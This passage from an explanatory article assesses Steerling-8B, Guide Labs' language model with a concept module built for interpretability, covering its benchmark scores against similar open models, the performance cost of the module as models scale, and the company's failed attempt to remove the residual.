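Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 57.8% for six open models of similar size. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing, and Steerling-8B beat two of them, Llama 2 and DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model. The gap is wider between versions trained to follow instructions, where Steerling-8B averages 33.6% on six benchmarks and five other models average 45.4%.

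We can't tell from these scores how much the module itself lowers performance, because Steerling-8B's main training run also included little mathematics or code, and most of the models it is compared with aren't diffusion models. A fair comparison would need an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same text without the module.

Guide Labs trained matched models at smaller sizes, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module increases prediction error by a small amount that stays the same as models grow. However, error fell faster with computing in the models that had the module, so the gap shrinks in the fitted curves. Taken literally, the curves even imply that models with the module would eventually predict text better than those without it. The researchers suspect that the smallest models distort the fit, since the module accounts for about 89% of the parameters in their 10-million-parameter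 models and handicaps them. The experiments are reasonable evidence against a gap that grows quickly with size, but they can't show how large it is in a big model.

There is clearer evidence that a model loses ability when it has to make predictions from the concepts alone. Guide Labs tried removing the residual, so that every prediction would have to go through the known and discovered concepts, but the model became so much less capable that the company kept the residual.

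All of these results for Steerling-8B come from Guide Labs, whereas researchers outside OpenAI have retrained and tested sparse models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 200 times as many parameters as Steerling-8B. Guide Labs expects the module to make up less than 1% of a model that large, assuming the library of concepts stays the same size. If a larger model learns many ideas that the 33,000 labels don't cover, the company will have to add labels or leave those ideas among the discovered concepts, which somebody still has to interpret.
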